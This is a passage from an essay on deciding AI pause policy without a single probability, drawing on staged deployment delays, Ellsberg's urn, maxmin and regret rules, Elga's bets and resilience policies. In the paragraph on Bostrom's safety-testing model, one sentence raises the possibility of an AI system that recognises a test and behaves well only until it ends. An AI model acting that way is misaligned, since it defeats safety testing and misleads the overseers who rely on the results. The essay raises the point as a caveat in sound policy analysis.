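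Rivals respond to companies' actions as well as to forecasts. Amodei wants Anthropic to be at or near the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that this leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. So when a company says its rivals would race anyway, its own racing may be part of the reason.

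### Splitting a pause into steps

A government decides only once whether to begin a ten-year pause, but a company could decide many times a year whether to hold back a new model for two weeks. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The developer could keep training in the meantime, so less progress would build up and arrive all at once when the wait ended. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

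Each wait is a small trial, and people can count the results. They can record how often a developer used a model early, how often testing found a serious problem, and whether rivals used the time to get ahead. These records bear directly on the weight that the official in the illustrative example had to guess. Suppose she starts by giving the restraint class 40%. If restraint is going to hold, she expects a rival to keep each wait with probability 90%, and otherwise with probability 50%. After the rival keeps one wait, Bayes's rule gives:

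(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 55%

After three waits in a row, the weight is about 80%, and a full pause looks clearly worthwhile. If the rival breaks the first wait, the weight falls to about 12%. Seeing how one wait turns out before deciding improves the official's expected result by about 0.48, so a trial is well worth running if it sacrifices a tenth as much as the full pause.

Tests of AI systems can be informative in the same way. In one of Bostrom's models, a new system's chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. He assumes that a system's probability of failing a safety test equals its risk of causing catastrophe. A single pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. Bostrom concludes that a developer should let test results guide when to launch, sooner after passes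 and later after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. His assumption about the tests is generous, because a system that could recognize a test might behave well until it was over.

Steps are checkable only if what they measure is hard to fake. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea as one part of a larger scheme but point out that developers could game it. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have high perplexity on ordinary text. Larsen and colleagues still prefer a concrete number to letting each company write its own argument that a model is safe.

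A series of kept promises is also weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. A rival might keep a dozen two-week waits because they barely set it back, then break the one that would lose it the lead. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built weapons laboratories, and an AI developer could similarly register some of its models and hide others. Negotiators can make the trials more informative by gradually lengthening the waits, so that each is harder to keep than the last. Even then, the waits would all concern models less capable than the one people most want to delay.

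## Choosing without a single probability

An official deciding whether to pause may have no good reason to put the chance that restraint will hold at 30% rather than 60%. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described much simpler gambles that many people face without settling on any probability.

His urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. One ball will come out at random. The player chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

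| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred I to II and IV to III. These are the bets with known chances, 30 in 90 for I and 60 in 90 for IV. But no probabilities for the three colors fit both choices. Someone who prefers I to II must think red more likely than black, so r > b. Someone who prefers IV to III must think "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow":

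b + y > r + y

which means that b > r. Attitudes to money can't explain the pattern, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing. The choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. Bets III and IV are just bets I and II with $100 added if the ball is yellow, and an addition that both bets share shouldn't change anyone's preference.

Ellsberg collected these answers informally. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, said they would obey Savage's axioms. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him, violated the axioms and stood by their choices after thinking it over. Many later experiments have found the same pattern, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), although some suggest it is rarer than people assume. The entry also mentions a more mundane explanation. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet on a hidden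 mixture may have rigged it, and players may suspect the same in an experiment. A player who does could still be using ordinary probabilities. A government facing a rival would be right to have a similar suspicion, because the rival can respond to the government's choices.

Knight imagined two people facing an urn of red and black balls, only one of whom knows the proportions. He thought the other would have to bet as though the chances were equal. Ellsberg later found that most of his respondents preferred an urn with exactly 50 balls of each color to one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they were betting on. This contradicts Knight's guess about the urn but fits his larger claim that people act on their trust in an estimate as well as on the estimate itself.

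Ellsberg called the missing factor ambiguity. It depends on how much information people have, how reliable it is and how well it agrees, so it can be high even when there is plenty of information, as with experts' conflicting estimates of AI risk. People will accept worse odds to avoid ambiguity, but only up to a point. Many of Ellsberg's respondents still preferred the urn with known odds when only 49 of its 100 balls would win, but he expected them to switch as those odds got worse.

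### A committee of probabilities

A person can hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The encyclopedia compares this to a committee whose members each have a complete and coherent set of credences. For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red a probability of 1/3, black anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow whatever remains. The members disagree about black and about yellow, but they all give "black or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3.

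Someone who writes down only a range for each event loses that agreement, and the loss can matter a great deal. Suppose a committee of three assesses a pause that costs 1, when a catastrophe would cost 100:

| Member | Chance of catastrophe if continuing | Chance if pausing | Value of continuing | Value of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 3% | −5 | −4 |
| Moderate | 20% | 15% | −20 | −16 |
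| Pessimist | 50% | 40% | −50 | −41 |

All three members would pause, even though their estimates of the danger differ tenfold. An official who saw only the two ranges, 5% to 50% and 3% to 40%, might conclude that nobody knows whether to pause, because the ranges overlap almost completely.

When the members disagree about what to do, the official needs a rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed one in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989. Their rule values each option at the lowest expected value that any member assigns to it, then selects the option with the highest such value. In Ellsberg's urn, bet I is worth $33 and bet II nothing, because there may be no black balls. Bet III is worth $33, because there may be no yellow balls, and bet IV is worth $67. A player who follows this rule therefore chooses bets I and IV, as most of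 Ellsberg's respondents did.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved a counterpart to Savage's theorem. They weakened the condition behind the sure-thing principle and added a new one, aversion to uncertainty. Suppose a player values a bet on black and a bet on yellow equally. If a coin toss decides which bet she gets, her chance of winning is half the black share plus half the yellow share, which is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow. The new condition requires her to like the coin toss at least as much as either bet alone. Anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as though she had a set of probabilities and judged each option by its worst expected value, and only one set fits her choices. The theorem shows that such a person is consistent, but it assumes aversion to uncertainty, so it doesn't show that anyone ought to have it.

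### Four rules for one pause

In the pause example, continuing has an expected value of −10, while pausing has an expected value of −7 if restraint holds and −12 if rivals overtake. Suppose the committee has a member for every possible probability that restraint holds, from 0 to 100%.

An official who wants the highest worst case continues, because her worst outcome is then −10 rather than −12. She might instead want to limit her regret, meaning how much worse she does than she would have done with the best available choice. If restraint holds, continuing is 3 worse than pausing, and if rivals overtake, pausing is 2 worse than continuing. Savage suggested minimizing the largest possible regret, which here means pausing. Levi's more permissive approach allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the set being considered. The simplest rule is to give both cases the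 same weight.

| Rule | Continuing | Pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst case | −10 | −12 | Continue |
| Smallest maximum regret | 3 | 2 | Pause |
| Best under some probability | Yes, if the weight on restraint is below 40% | Yes, if it is above 40% | Either |
| Equal weights | −10 | −9.5 | Pause |

The official has avoided choosing a probability, but she has to defend a decision rule, and the policy depends on which rule she picks. People who disagreed about whether restraint would hold can continue to disagree by preferring different rules.

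Each rule is hard to defend to someone who dislikes its result. Equal weights amount to a single probability of 50%, and Ellsberg noted that such averaging never breaks Savage's axioms. The result also depends, as it did for Laplace, on how she divides the cases. If she splits "rivals overtake" into "openly" and "in secret", restraint gets a weight of one third, pausing is worth about −10.3, and she should continue.

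Minimizing regret has a stranger defect, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a crash program to build advanced AI, with an expected value of −14 if restraint would have held and −8 if rivals would have overtaken. The largest regret is now 4 for pausing, 3 for continuing and 7 for the crash program. The figure for pausing comes from the case where rivals would have overtaken, in which the crash program does better than pausing by 4. The official should now continue instead of pausing, even though the added option has the largest regret of the three.

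Looking only at the worst case ignores how believable it is. Ellsberg thought it would almost never be the only thing worth knowing about an option, and his own rule mixes it with the best estimate:

(confidence × best estimate) + (1 − confidence) × worst case

If the official's best estimate for pausing is −9.5 and her confidence in it is 50%, pausing scores −10.75 and she continues. She pauses only if her confidence is above 80%. This method seems closer to how careful people think, but "confidence" is one more number that nobody can measure.

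The permissive rule is the most modest of the four and the least helpful, because it lets a minister who already wanted to pause do so and lets her successor do the opposite. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines modesty with a way to decide. It calls choosing one option over another objectively rational if every member of the committee rates that option at least as high, and subjectively rational if the option has the better worst case. The second test can settle choices on which the members disagree. They disagree in the pause example, so the official would apply the worst-case test and continue.

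### Who sits on the committee

Someone still has to choose the ends of a range. If the range's lowest weight for restraint is at least 41%, pausing is better under all four rules. If it is 39%, an official who follows the worst-case rule continues. She may have turned to a range because she couldn't tell 39% from 41%, but her decision now depends on telling them apart at the lower end.

It might seem safest to admit every weight from 0 to 100%, but a person who does this can never learn anything. Recall the proposal to test rivals with a series of short waits, each of which a rival keeps with probability 90% if restraint is going to hold and 50% otherwise. A committee member who starts at 0% stays at 0% however many waits the rival keeps, so the range stays as wide as it was. Starting with a range from 10% to 90% works much better:

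| Waits the rival has kept | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 39% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 99% |

Once four waits have been kept, even the most doubtful member's probability is above 40%, and every rule favors the pause. But the official reaches this result only because she left out the people who were certain, which required her to judge that nobody's evidence justified certainty.

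The same problem affects appeals to precaution. Supporters of a pause often argue that people should hold back from an activity that might cause irreversible harm until they know it is safe. But a pause also has a catastrophic worst case, because a reckless rival could take the lead. Suppose the worst outcome of continuing is a catastrophe, scored at −100, and the worst outcome of pausing is the same catastrophe plus the losses from pausing, scored at −101. An official who compared only these two figures would continue even if a pause cut the risk from 90% to 1%.

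People who call for precaution usually mean guarding against the worst *plausible* case, and judging what is plausible means judging probability. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the choice therefore depends on which probability distributions the official includes. Suppose that in one distribution the chance of catastrophe is 30% if development continues, and rivals recognize the danger and hold back. In another, the chance is 2% and rivals race. As in the original example, a pause removes 40% of the risk if rivals hold back and increases it by a tenth if they overtake. The worst case is then −30 for continuing and −19 for pausing, so the official should pause. If she adds a third distribution, in which the chance is 30% and rivals race anyway, the worst case for pausing becomes −34 and she should continue.

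The two sides are therefore disagreeing about whether that third person is credible, and precaution alone can't tell them.

Ellsberg noticed another bias in caution of this kind. People think they know the odds of carrying on as usual but know they are unsure about a change, so his rule favors current practice, "even perhaps at high risk". He added that their confidence about current practice may be self-deceptive. The pause example has this bias because it gives one figure for continuing and two for pausing, although nobody measured the 10%. It is also unclear which choice counts as carrying on as usual, because continuing keeps the present policy but creates systems that have never existed, while a pause changes the policy but avoids creating them.

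### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to use sets of probabilities at all. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues against them, but first gives a good example in their favor. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It is hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Having little evidence isn't enough to cause this difficulty, since people know almost nothing about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, yet 50% is clearly the right probability.

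The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks that when evidence is incomplete or ambiguous the proper response is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". He thinks even a person with unlimited intelligence should have a range of probabilities given the same evidence about the bag, because an exact number would imply knowledge that the evidence doesn't provide. Keynes would have agreed with much of this.

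Elga replies by asking what such a person should do. Suppose that someone's probability for an AI treaty by 2030 ranges from 10% to 80%. A bookmaker tells her in advance that he will offer her two bets, one right after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if there is a treaty and wins $15 if there isn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if there is a treaty and loses $10 if there isn't.

Taking both bets guarantees her $5. A person with a single probability always takes at least one, since A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But a person with the range may refuse A because its expected value is negative at 80%, then refuse B because its expected value is negative at 10%, and so give up a certain gain she could foresee. Levi's rule permits refusing both. Applying the worst-case rule to each bet separately requires it, because the worst expected values are −$5 for A and −$7.50 for B.

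She could avoid this by betting as though her probability were the middle of the range, 45%. Elga objects that if her evidence doesn't support a probability of exactly 45%, it is just as odd for that evidence to require her to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. In a later correction, he added that the midpoint rule is worse than he had thought, because the philosopher Sarah Moss had shown that a person who follows it can bet in ways that no single probability would explain.

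Elga uses the case of Sally, who cares only about money, to answer the natural reply that someone offered both bets should consider them together. One day Sally refuses bet A and is then offered bet B. Another day she is offered only bet B. Her beliefs and the sums at stake are the same on both days, so he thinks refusing B can't be irrational on one day and reasonable on the other.

*Decision making under indeterminacy* offers two replies to this objection. A person can stay undecided but keep track of her past choices, so that the next one doesn't conflict with them. Or, when she is forced to act, she can make up her mind on an arbitrary basis and stick to that decision. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) likewise argue against Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

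Governments can easily fall into Elga's trap. Suppose one ministry considers paying for inspectors who could verify an AI treaty, which would gain $15 billion if there is a treaty and lose $10 billion if there isn't. A year later, another ministry considers defenses against a rival's AI, which would lose $10 billion if there is a treaty and gain $15 billion if there isn't. Each ministry refuses because its project looks bad at one end of the range of probabilities for a treaty, and the country gives up a guaranteed $5 billion. The ministries could avoid this by adopting a single probability, but also by putting both projects in one budget. Elga's argument therefore seems to show that people who use ranges must coordinate their choices over time, which is a burden for governments because their members change every few years.

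Imprecise probabilities are also harder to score. A forecaster with a single probability gets her best expected Brier score by reporting what she believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem showing that no scoring rule can do the same for imprecise probabilities. They argue that Joyce therefore can't hold both that credences may be imprecise and that credences are rational because of their accuracy. In practice, an official can't hold an adviser to "between 10% and 80%" in the way he could hold her to 30%.

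This dispute has already reached AI strategy. DiGiovanni argues that concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer any action, including work to reduce AI risk. The argument depends on probabilities that aren't sharp. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026), a post about Elga's paper, Vasco Grilo agrees with Elga and so isn't concerned by DiGiovanni's argument. One commenter replied that ranges needn't lead to paralysis, because a person might doubt each of two projects separately but see that a combination is better than doing nothing, as with Elga's bets.

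Even if Elga is right, officials could still disagree about pausing, because he doesn't claim that a given body of evidence permits only one probability. An official who is exactly 35% confident that restraint will hold should continue, and one who is exactly 45% confident should pause, but both could meet his standard for rational belief.

### Policies that are said to need no probability

Some people hope to avoid choosing either a probability or a decision rule by finding a policy that works whatever the odds are. Kay and King recommend plans that can survive surprises. Years before their book, researchers at RAND had developed a more systematic approach called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer to test a plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the combinations in which it does badly, and try to improve the plan.

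Analysts who did this for the pause example would arrive at the same 40% threshold. The official then only has to judge which side of 40% is more believable, without settling on an exact figure. This helps because many people who couldn't defend 55% could defend "more than 40%". The official still has to make a judgment about probability, though, and analysts can introduce one by accident when they count scenarios. With ten weights spread evenly from 5% to 95%, pausing does better in six, but with ten spread evenly from 5% to 50%, it does better in only two.

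Searching for a better plan is more promising than the count. Suppose that, for an extra cost of 0.5, a government can protect its companies' models from theft, and that this lowers the risk when rivals try to overtake from 11% to 8%. Pausing with this protection is worth −7.5 if restraint holds and −9.5 if it doesn't. Both values are better than −10, so the official should pause under every rule in the table. But the plan works only if protection brings the risk below 8.5%, and nobody can look up how well the protection would hold against a determined state.

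Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates of AI risk" and helpful even if the risk is negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they call their general approach resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. A minister can justify such policies to people who think the danger is imaginary. For example, better protection for hospitals and power grids against hackers is worth having even if no AI ever escapes human control.

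Aryeh Englander, commenting under their original essay, accepted this test but thought it was incomplete. When nobody knows the risk, he asked, shouldn't governments also make sure their policies would help if the risk is high?

His question exposes what a resilience policy assumes when it leaves restrictions out. Suppose, with invented figures, that resilience costs nothing on balance and removes a tenth of the risk, and that a successful pause would cost 1 and remove 40% of what remains. If R is the risk without either policy, adding the pause is worthwhile when:

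0.4 × 0.9 × R × 100 > 1

which means that R is above about 2.8%. A government that relies on resilience alone is acting as though the risk is lower than that, or as though a pause would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect restrictions to backfire, but a policy that rests on that forecast isn't neutral between estimates.

Their essay contains other hints about the range they have in mind. They accept that officials who simply multiplied probabilities by losses might consider measures as drastic as stopping AI development even if the risk of catastrophe were only 1%. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

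Whether to release the most capable models openly also depends on the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can ask people to give up the benefits of open models because of a speculative danger. If those benefits are worth 0.5 and open release increases the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth of its existing level, release is worthwhile when that risk is below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% would oppose release, and would add that nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

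In examples like these, an official doesn't need a single probability to choose a policy that is better than the alternative at both the lowest and the highest credible risk. Expected value changes in a straight line as the risk changes, so the policy is also better at every risk in between. Research into ways of checking whether rivals are keeping an agreement probably qualifies, because it is cheap and would be useful for many kinds of agreement. A long pause fails if the risk is negligible, because it has drawbacks and prevents nothing. An all-out race fails if the risk is high and the leader can't control what it builds.
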